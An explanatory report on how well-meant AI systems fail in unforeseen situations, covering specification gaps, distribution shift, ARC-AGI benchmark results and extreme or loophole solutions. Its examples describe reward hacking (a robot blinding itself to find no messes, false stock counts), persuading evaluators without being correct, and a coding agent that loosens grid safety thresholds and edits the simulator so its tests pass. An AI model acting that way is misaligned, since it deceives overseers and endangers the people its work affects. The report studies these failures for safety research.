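# How imperfectly built advanced AI systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee

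## What counts as an imperfectly built system and a novel situation

An imperfectly built AI system is one whose makers meant well but whose objective, training or judgment has a flaw that ordinary use does not reveal. It may be a driverless car, a chatbot or an AI agent, which completes tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands. Such a system can pass its tests, do useful work for months, and then cause harm nobody intended in a situation its makers never thought about. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list badly specified objectives and unexpected generalization (applying a lesson from training to cases where it does not hold) among the causes of dangerous behavior that require no malice in the machine.

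### How an AI system gets its behavior

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so a person can in principle work out from the code what it will do in a given case. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that in modern AI, a learning process produces the structure that controls the system's behavior, and that this structure is contained in the system's weights, a mass of numbers that people cannot read the way they read a program.

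The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make the general-purpose systems now in wide use. They first gather and filter large amounts of text, images or other data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights whenever it makes a mistake, such as predicting the wrong next word in a sentence. Pre-training takes weeks or months and produces a model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

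Developers then train the model further on examples of the work they want it to do. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called a reward, may come from people who judge the outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

The developer also gives the model standing written instructions in plain language before each task. The company that deploys the system often adds its own, and the user adds a request. Developers also connect the model to other software, such as filters, a web browser, or tools through which it can act. Once in use, the system faces whatever situations arise, while its developers monitor it for problems and issue updates.

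People supply examples, scores and sentences, but they never write down what the system should do in every case. Training fills in the rest, which lets these systems handle requests that nobody prepared them for. It also means that nobody has inspected most of what they will do.

### Where a flaw can sit

A system can be flawed in what people told it to do, in what it learned, or in how it carries out a task. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI agent to order its medicines. The agent reads the stock records, forecasts what the wards will use and places orders on suppliers' websites. Its developer trained it in a simulated pharmacy, with a reward that rose when the shelves stayed full and fell with every dollar spent. The hospital added a page of rules telling the agent to keep ten days' supply of every essential drug, stay within the budget and ask the chief pharmacist about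 any order above $20,000. The agent does the job well for a year.

Then a fire at a factory cuts the region's supply of a cheap antibiotic. The hospital is down to four days' stock, so the agent buys everything the local wholesaler has left, for well under $20,000, and two smaller hospitals nearby run out. The flaw is in the specification, which is everything that tells a system what to do (the reward, the examples, the written rules and the instructions). *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the word about as broadly, and attributes this kind of error to a gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented. Neither the reward nor the rules covered other hospitals. In an ordinary month the omission does no harm, because the wholesaler has plenty for everyone.

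A different flaw shows up when the heart clinic switches to a new blood thinner. In training, the drugs that wards used one month were nearly always the drugs they needed the next, so the agent learned to order by past use. It keeps stocking the old blood thinner and orders almost none of the new one, which has no record of past use. The instruction to order what patients will need was correct, but the agent had learned to treat past use as a stand-in for need.

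The agent can also fail while using the supplier's website, even if its rules and forecast are sound. Suppose the site times out while the agent is ordering a refrigerated vaccine. The agent resubmits the order five times without checking whether the earlier attempts went through, and six deliveries arrive at a pharmacy with refrigerator space for one. If asked, the same agent would explain that an order's status should be checked before repeating it, but it fails to apply that knowledge in the middle of a long task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which catalogs sources of failure for engineers, includes failures of planning and action as additional sources for agents, and lists timeouts and changed interfaces among the faults that outside tools introduce.

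In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) also sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong. An objective is wrong if maximizing it leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The antibiotic purchase fits this definition, since a better forecaster would only have bought the stock sooner. The fault lies in learning if the system would have behaved correctly given perfect beliefs, as the agent would have done with the blood thinner. An intermediate category covers cases where the designers can recognize good behavior but cannot practically check for it often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few judgments.

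Their scheme has no separate category for lapses in execution. It predates agents built on language models, which carry out long chains of steps using other companies' software. A rough test for such a lapse is to run the task again. The lapse will often disappear, whereas a bad rule or a badly learned one tends to produce the same bad order each time.

Real incidents will not always fit only one of these categories. A written rule against repeating an order before checking its status would have prevented the six vaccine deliveries, so an investigator could attribute them to a gap in the specification. More training on unreliable websites might also have prevented them, so the investigator could instead attribute them to a gap in learning. How people classify a flaw depends partly on which fix they think the makers should have made.

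### Two senses of "novel"

People call a situation novel when the system has not encountered it before, and also when the designers did not foresee it, but either can be true without the other.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. A situation is new to the system if it falls outside that range, or if it was so rare in training that the system learned little from it. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the situations met in use differ from those in training. Whether a situation is new to the designers depends on what they imagined, wrote rules for and tested. A situation can easily be new to the designers but not to the system. No one has read all the data behind a large model, so it may have learned from thousands of cases that its designers never considered. The reverse is true when designers worry about a hazard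 for which they have no data.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their argument with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Three of the four combinations below come from their paper, and the one involving the battery was invented for this report.

| | The designers foresaw it | The designers did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the system | The robot comes across a candy wrapper on an office floor, as it often did in training, and throws it away. | The robot's reward depends on finding no messes. In training it disables its own vision, finds none, and collects the reward. |
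| New to the system | The owner moves the robot from an office to a factory floor, where its cleaning methods may be dangerous. | A damaged lithium battery leaks in an office, and the robot goes at the spill with a wet mop. |

The factory floor is the easier kind of novelty to deal with because the designers foresaw it. They can forbid moving the robot there, train it on factories, or give it a fallback, which is an action, such as stopping or asking a person, that a system takes when it judges that it cannot proceed safely. But Amodei and colleagues worried most about bad decisions that are silent and unpredictable, and a robot that does not detect the difference between an office and a factory will never use its fallback. Such failures are well documented in real systems. Bengio and colleagues list image classifiers that mislabel pictures when the lighting or background changes, even though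 any engineer could have foreseen such changes.

In the case of the robot with its vision off, the situation is new only to the designers. The robot has met it repeatedly in training and has learned the behavior that was rewarded. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would therefore not go off, and the robot could be both confident and, by the measure it learned from, right. Bengio and colleagues describe a real experiment with the same pattern, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. The systems had ample practice with the evaluators, but the designers had not allowed for how far an evaluator's approval could drift from the truth.

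With the leaking battery, the robot has neither protection, because it has no relevant experience and its designers wrote no rule. A sensible person might hesitate at an unfamiliar chemical smell, but the robot will hesitate only if its designers built in some general form of caution that does not depend on a list of hazards.

Both kinds of novelty come in degrees. Every situation differs from the training data in some detail, but most of these differences don't affect what the system should do. Developers can also foresee part of a situation and miss the rest. The developer of the hospital agent surely knew that drug shortages happen, and may have tested one, but never imagined a shortage that the agent's own buying would make worse for a nearby hospital.

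### Mistakes and misalignment

In ordinary usage, a mistake is a harmful act by a system that did not know the act would cause the harm, while misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give an example of a mistake in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that it needs maintenance, and causes an outage. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny but that the system knows are incorrect. By this usage, the hospital agent that ordered its vaccine six times made a mistake. An agent that had learned to enter false counts in the stock records, because records of full shelves earned the same reward as shelves that were actually full,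 would be misaligned. The distinction depends heavily on what "know" means. Shah and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include even an "instinctive" bias left over from training, and they warn that their risk areas overlap. The antibiotic purchase is hard to classify because the answer depends on whether the agent had any grasp that other hospitals needed the drug. Researchers disagree about whether mistakes and misalignment are separate risks at all.

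### Where the concern came from

In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compared an AI agent with a bridge. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe by relying on well-understood properties in a limited range of circumstances. It was unclear to the organization how anyone could do the same for a highly capable agent that would operate in a wide variety of circumstances.

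The comparison drew on Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford and an adviser to the organization. A bridge has very few tasks, mainly to stay up, so a few measurable properties, such as tensile strength, are enough to guarantee its safety. Steinhardt saw no similarly short list for an AI system, which may have any number of tasks. He added that a fast system that learns from experience may change too quickly for the usual trial and error to work.

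Bridges, too, sometimes fail in conditions their designers did not foresee. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate gale in 1940 because its designers had not accounted for how wind could make the deck twist. But a bridge's job stays the same for decades, and engineers could add the effect of wind to the list of things they check. It is much less clear that such a list for a general-purpose agent would ever stop growing.

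Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, another of the organization's advisers, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others the following year. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. Amodei and colleagues wanted to discuss accidents, by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior", without having to invoke superintelligent machines. They treated accidents as practical defects of machine learning that researchers could already study by experiment.

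*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also predicted that defects would matter more as systems gained autonomy. A system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, but one that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original paper's problems with real deployments, looking for aspects of each that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

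Steinhardt's short list of properties has still not appeared. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but that even developers often cannot predict a model's specific failures or show that they will not occur.

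## Distribution shift: when the inputs differ from the training data

Most machine learning theory assumes that a system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. If it does, then with enough data, its error rate in training will be close to its error rate in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what remains of this guarantee when the assumption fails. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group of users' email and then used by someone new. People generally agree on what counts as spam, so the filter should still work to some extent. But the new user gets a different mix of mail, so the old error rate no longer applies.

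### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A training example pairs an input, x, with its correct answer, y. For the spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam". The joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of meeting each pair, and a distribution shift is any difference between P(x, y) in training and P(x, y) in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

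P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Researchers name the simplest shifts after the probability that changes. P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each answer is. P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a study in which face classification models trained mostly on white faces did poorly on other faces. Models of the same design did better overall when trained on a balanced set.

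In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Flu produces the same symptoms in January as in July, but a person who coughs in January is far more likely to have it.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the correct answer for the same input changes. (The strict definition also requires P(x) to stay fixed.) *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. An applicant with a given salary and debts might repay in a good year but default in a recession. The hospital agent's trouble with the new blood thinner was also concept shift, because the same record of past use now required a different order. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any system that learns from examples. The old examples contain no information about the new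 relationship, and no system can be robust to every way that relationship might change.

Real shifts are often mixtures, and Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes the criticism that covariate and label shift alone are not enough to describe common tasks. Some researchers prefer to classify shifts by their cause. Michel's thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a shift caused by the way people made a dataset. Researchers had asked paid writers to write a sentence that contradicted a given one. The writers often added "not" or "never", so models learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The models then failed on pairs where the second sentence contained "not" but followed from the first.

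### A screening model in a healthier population

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a system's alarms unreliable even if its accuracy on each class is the same as in testing. Suppose a model screens patients for a disease with 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients) and 90% specificity (it raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones). Its developers tested it at a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, and a health service then uses it on the general public, of whom 1% are ill. For every 1,000 patients at the clinic, the model raises about 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 10% of its alarms are false. For every 1,000 members of the public, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 92% are false.

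| | Specialist clinic | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | about 8% |

The model and the disease are unchanged, but there are so many more healthy people that false alarms among 10% of them far outnumber the few real cases. The model's overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so a health service that monitored only accuracy would miss the problem while its doctors called in eleven healthy people for every ill one.

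The error is easy to correct for anyone who knows what has shifted. The model raised alarms for 50% of patients at the clinic, but raises them for only 10.8% of the public. If ill people in the public look like those at the clinic, doctors can use simple algebra to work out from the alarm rate that 1% of the public has the disease, and discount each alarm accordingly.

But the same 10.8% also fits a covariate shift, in which fewer people have scans that trigger an alarm, but an alarm still means a 90% chance of illness and no alarm a 10% chance, just as at the clinic. The disease rate would then be about 19%. The number of alarms cannot show which shift has occurred. More generally, under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), no one can tell label shift from covariate shift from the data alone. Telling them apart requires examining a sample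 of patients, including some for whom the model raised no alarm, to find out who is actually ill.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues derived a limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. They call the setting that supplied the training data the source and the setting of use the target. Leaving aside a correction for sampling, their result is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

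The source error is how often the model is wrong on cases like those it was trained on. Developers can measure and try to reduce it.

The divergence measures how different the two sets of inputs are for models of the type in use. Any two models from the class that the developers are choosing among disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates that any pair produces. Estimating it requires inputs from both settings but no correct answers. Roughly, a developer trains a second model to tell source inputs from target inputs, and if it does no better than a coin toss, the divergence is close to zero.

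The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both, so learning from the source is a poor way to prepare for the target.

To prove the bound, let h be the trained model and h* the one that achieves λ. On target inputs, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target inputs is at most their disagreement rate on source inputs plus the largest gap. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus the gap plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors. If the source error is 5%, the gap 8 percentage points and λ 3%, the model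 will be wrong on at most 16% of target cases.

None of this helps with an unforeseen situation from which there are no data, because estimating the divergence requires a sample of target inputs. Computing λ also requires the correct answers for the target. Instead of estimating λ, Ben-David and colleagues assume that some model does well on both the training and target data, but concept shift can make that assumption false.

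The published theorem includes a correction for sampling, which grows without limit as the number of target examples falls toward zero. Even for a very simple class, such as linear rules with nine inputs, the formula requires about 445,000 unlabeled examples from each setting to shrink the correction to ten percentage points at 95% confidence. A modern language model is far more flexible than that. If a second model can separate the two sets of inputs perfectly, half the divergence alone is 100%, so the bound permits any error rate.

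The bound also applies to average error, so a model with a target error of 2% can still be wrong every time in the one case in fifty that matters most. But a bound too loose to be useful does not mean that a system will fail. Models often do much better than the bound guarantees, and how much better has to be measured.

### What researchers measured on images

Early measurements came mainly from image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, ImageNet-V2. The same year Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points.

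WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, covers distribution shifts that arise in practical uses. One task is to detect tumors in tissue slides. A model was right about 93% of the time on slides from the hospitals in its training data and about 70% of the time on slides from a new hospital. Plaut cites a similar result for networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays.

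These figures describe the models of their day. John Miller and colleagues reported a more lasting finding in 2021, after comparing large numbers of models on many shifts. For most shifts, accuracy on the shifted data rose almost linearly with accuracy on familiar data. A developer could therefore make a model better at handling strange photographs by making it better at ordinary ones. The tumor slides were one exception, since models that were about equally accurate at the familiar hospitals could differ widely in accuracy at the new one.

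### Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Shift is harder to measure in a language model, because hardly anyone outside its developer knows what was in its training data. Plaut cites 2025 research in which language models of all sizes did worse under shift in a wide range of settings. Another approach is to invent tasks that should be new to any system. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

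Scores on these puzzles are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. In the annual competition, where programs must run without internet access, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

But the puzzles may no longer have been new to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could make them familiar, on purpose or not. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training data cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that a new puzzle requires little adaptation.

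The Foundation believes that something like this happened, and cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The Foundation gave the model the puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the test or explaining that the numbers stood for colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the color code that ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, though it does not show how much of the score they account for.

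The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to prepare for. It consists of small games on a grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to act, see what happens, and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. The designers avoided language, numbers and resemblance to existing games. As a practical check for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time.

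People could solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Later models closed the gap. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

Part of that jump came from the software around the model. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* traced much of GPT-5.6's confusion to a test setup that threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports results from two setups. In the standard one, which treats all companies' models alike, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. In the other, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, Astra reached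 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Faisal gives later scores in the standard setup of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

How well a system handles unfamiliar situations depends on both the model and the software around it. If a company connects a capable model to software that discards the model's working notes, the system may lose much of the adaptability that the developer measured.

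Success on the older puzzles has also been a poor guide to success on the games. Among the results that ARC Prize lists for September to November 2026 are these:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

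Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score nearly the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Differences in setup could explain some of this gap, since by Faisal's figures, changing the setup alone moved the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 48 points. Someone who had seen only the first two columns would still have had no reason to expect the gap. The straight line that Miller and colleagues found for image models does not seem to hold when the kind of task changes.

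The best systems appear to learn the games as they play. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote compact notes on each game's objects and rules in its own shorthand. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a much smaller open model running on a single graphics card. His agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and recorded in files which ones they had confirmed or ruled out. They did no training on the test games. Developers may have trained the underlying models on many similar games of their own making, but Astra must still have worked out each game's particular rules while playing it.

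ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In the games, a wrong move only uses up a turn, some games have an undo button, and the level ends when the player has won. An agent that ordered drugs by trial and error would do harm while it learned, and it might never find out whether it had succeeded. A high score also does not show that a system will use its skill for the goal its makers intended.

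### Whether scale makes new situations rare

These results strengthen the optimistic argument that distribution shift was mainly a problem of small models and narrow datasets. On this view, if a model has learned from a large part of what people have written, its training data already cover most of what an ordinary user will ask. Really new situations become rarer as training data grow broader. The newest systems can also work out unfamiliar rules on the spot, so they may cope with much of what remains.

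This is largely right as a description of everyday use, but the coverage is uneven. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. Later success on ARC-AGI-3 fits those conditions, because wins in a game can be checked automatically. Many consequential tasks have no such check, and nobody can produce large amounts of verified practice for them.

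Plaut's main reply is that the world keeps changing, so an agent may eventually meet a situation that was not possible when its developers trained it. No amount of data from before a drug existed will show how patients respond to it. But something new may not differ much from what came before. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data end. The game is a sequel, and what the model had learned about similar games probably helped. Most new drugs, laws and products also resemble earlier ones. Failure is more likely when something new looks familiar but differs in an important way.

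Rare inputs also come up often when a system handles enough tasks. If it handles ten million tasks a day and one in a million is truly unfamiliar, it encounters ten unfamiliar tasks every day, probably with nobody watching.

AI itself also causes some of the change. Once a company deploys a model that refuses dangerous requests, some people start writing requests designed to get past the refusals. Plaut counts these "jailbreaks", which would not exist without the model, as a distribution shift. AI can also cause a shift without anyone intending harm. If every hospital in a region used a copy of the same ordering agent, all the copies would react to news of a shortage in the same way within minutes. They would have learned from a market in which buyers acted separately and at different speeds, but the market would have stopped working that way once the hospitals adopted them. The more widely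 people use a system, the less accurately its training data describe the world it works in, because the data come from before its release.

Developers can retrain the system on fresh data, which is often enough. Retraining works when the errors are visible, the world changes more slowly than the updates arrive, and people can repair the harm in the meantime. A spam filter meets all three conditions, but an agent that buys up a region's antibiotics in one morning does harm that people cannot repair before the next update.

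Plaut also argues that some shifts create an ambiguity that the training data cannot resolve. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on counters that were always clear, and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, and learning faster would not help because the data doesn't contain the answer. Plaut grants that a developer could add vases to the training data, and a robot built on a language model would know from text that people care about vases. But even a broadly trained robot could not know whether its owner is keeping the chipped mug beside the machine or has put it out to be thrown away, because text about other people's kitchens doesn't show what this owner wants.

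## Incomplete specification: objectives and rules that leave cases out

A specification can fail because it has no instruction for a case, as when a robot finds a chipped mug beside the coffee machine, or because it has a definite instruction that is wrong for the case. People can check a specification only against the cases they think of. If it gives the right answer in all of them, they have some reason to trust it, but many other rules would give the same answers in those cases and different answers in cases nobody considered. In an ordinary month, for example, the hospital agent would have placed the same orders under a rule that also protected other hospitals.

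A system that searches for the highest score tends to find gaps like this, which a system choosing its actions at random would rarely hit. When an objective leaves out a drawback, actions with that drawback are not penalized for it, so they score well, and a better search finds them more reliably.

### When an objective omits something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about such omissions. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until it can raise that objective no further.

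Suppose a clinic divides 100 staff hours a week between seeing patients (a) and following up on test results (b). The true value of the work is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The clinic gives its scheduling system an objective that rewards only √a, because visits are easy to count.

| Hours on visits (a) | Hours on follow-up (b) | Objective (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
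|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The clinic starts with 20 hours of visits and at first lets the system reassign only 30 hours. The system splits the hours evenly between visits and follow-up, and both its score and the true value rise. The managers see a real improvement and let it reassign all the hours. It then assigns every hour to visits. Its score keeps rising, but the true value falls to 10, well below where the clinic started. The last hour it moves adds 0.05 to the value of visits and takes away 1 from the value of follow-up. The objective was flawed from the start, but the flaw did no harm until the system had more options, which is one reason good behavior in tests may not carry over.

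Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If the system still left even one hour for follow-up, it could raise its score by moving part of that hour to visits, so the process would not yet have settled.

That outcome isn't always bad, since the omitted attribute might be worth very little. The main theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any given level. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) This tends to hold when each attribute yields less and less utility for the resources it uses. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Follow-up can't go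 below zero hours, so the true value for the clinic stops falling at 10. If the objective had left out the clinic's bank balance, and the system could borrow, the true value could fall much further.

Under these conditions, it does not matter which attributes the designer includes or what route the robot takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The system eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start, whichever two of these they put in the objective.

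The theorem does not establish how soon the harm arrives, and a system with little time or few options may never cause it. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If follow-up made later visits quicker, even a system whose objective counted only visits would preserve some follow-up.

The theorem also covers only attributes that the objective leaves out entirely. If the clinic's objective counted follow-up at half its true value, the system would settle on 80 hours of visits and 20 of follow-up, for a true value of 13.4, which is no worse than the start. If the objective counted follow-up at a tenth of its true value, follow-up would get about one hour and the true value would be 10.9. An objective that gives roughly the right weight to everything people value can therefore do much better than one that leaves something out.

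Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. At the clinic, where every hour is already in use, this would prevent the harmful change but also the helpful one. It would also be hard to build, because the robot would have to protect things that nobody had listed. The other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A manager who checked the clinic's schedule every week could stop the system at an even split, but that would be too slow for the hospital agent.

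Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much a designer would have to spell out to make a fixed objective safe. They studied objectives that score outcomes and leave the choice of actions to a highly capable system. Naming one safe outcome is not enough, because it may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must also cover alternatives. In simplified form, their result is:

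information needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. D is the information needed to raise the odds of a safe outcome from their level under an arbitrary objective to the level the designer requires.

In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, p is one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, then D is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits. A developer could easily supply that much, which is roughly the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues are far more pessimistic because they think that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

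Their basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number of groups would still be enormous. Much therefore depends on how far a system can extend one human judgment to other cases, which language models do fairly well.

### Extreme solutions and failed patches

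The clinic's managers thought of schedules similar to the current one and did not imagine a week with no follow-up. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for a highest-scoring option that the designers did not consider and would not want. Designers choose an objective because the highest-scoring option they can think of is a good one, but the system searches a larger set of options and finds one that scores higher.

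In a 2009 talk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek to compress its sensory data increasingly well. He expected this to lead to science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score higher by building a device that encrypted a very regular stream of ones and zeros and later revealed the key. The data would look random until the key appeared, and would then compress to almost nothing. The AI could repeat this forever without learning anything about the universe.

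Edge instantiation is the tendency of the best-scoring solution to lie at an extreme of what is possible. The article *Edge instantiation* cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values, as happened to follow-up at the clinic. In another example, a system told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its objective counts more water as better. Capping the score at a full cauldron may not solve the problem, because the system could still build helpers to keep refilling the cauldron and so raise the probability that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

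Designers can forbid a bad solution they discover, but the system may then turn to the nearest unblocked strategy, a close variant that the ban does not cover. If the clinic requires at least 10 hours of follow-up, the system will schedule exactly 10. The true value will be 12.6, which is better than 10 but still worse than before the clinic installed the system. Similarly, if the hospital forbids its purchasing agent to take more than half of a wholesaler's remaining stock in one order, the agent can place four orders in a row, each for half of what is left. It will then have bought 94% of the antibiotic without breaking the rule.

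*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions under which to expect this. The system must be searching for ways to reach a result, so that banning one route leaves its aim in place. The setting must be too complicated for anyone to list every close substitute, and the system must lack an exact criterion for what people value. Banning the center square in tic-tac-toe works because no other square is almost the center, but banning the use of heroin to make people happy leaves many chemicals with similar effects. People sometimes respond to new laws in the same way, by switching to something that is still barely legal. One reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cited a real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which several times found a similar strategy for a naval wargame after the rules changed.

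Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can usually fix a particular failure once someone has identified it. In their example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs a power grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. To reduce outages, the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both changes, but it would have to think of them first, along with every other way to lower the outage count while making a blackout more likely.

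*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests treating patches as examples of a more general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, and its owner adds a ban each time. The robot could infer that it should not break vases of any color. More ambitiously, it might infer from bans on vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings that it should not lock up small children. A reader objected that people already interpret instructions this way. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break the other vases.

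### How contracts cope with gaps

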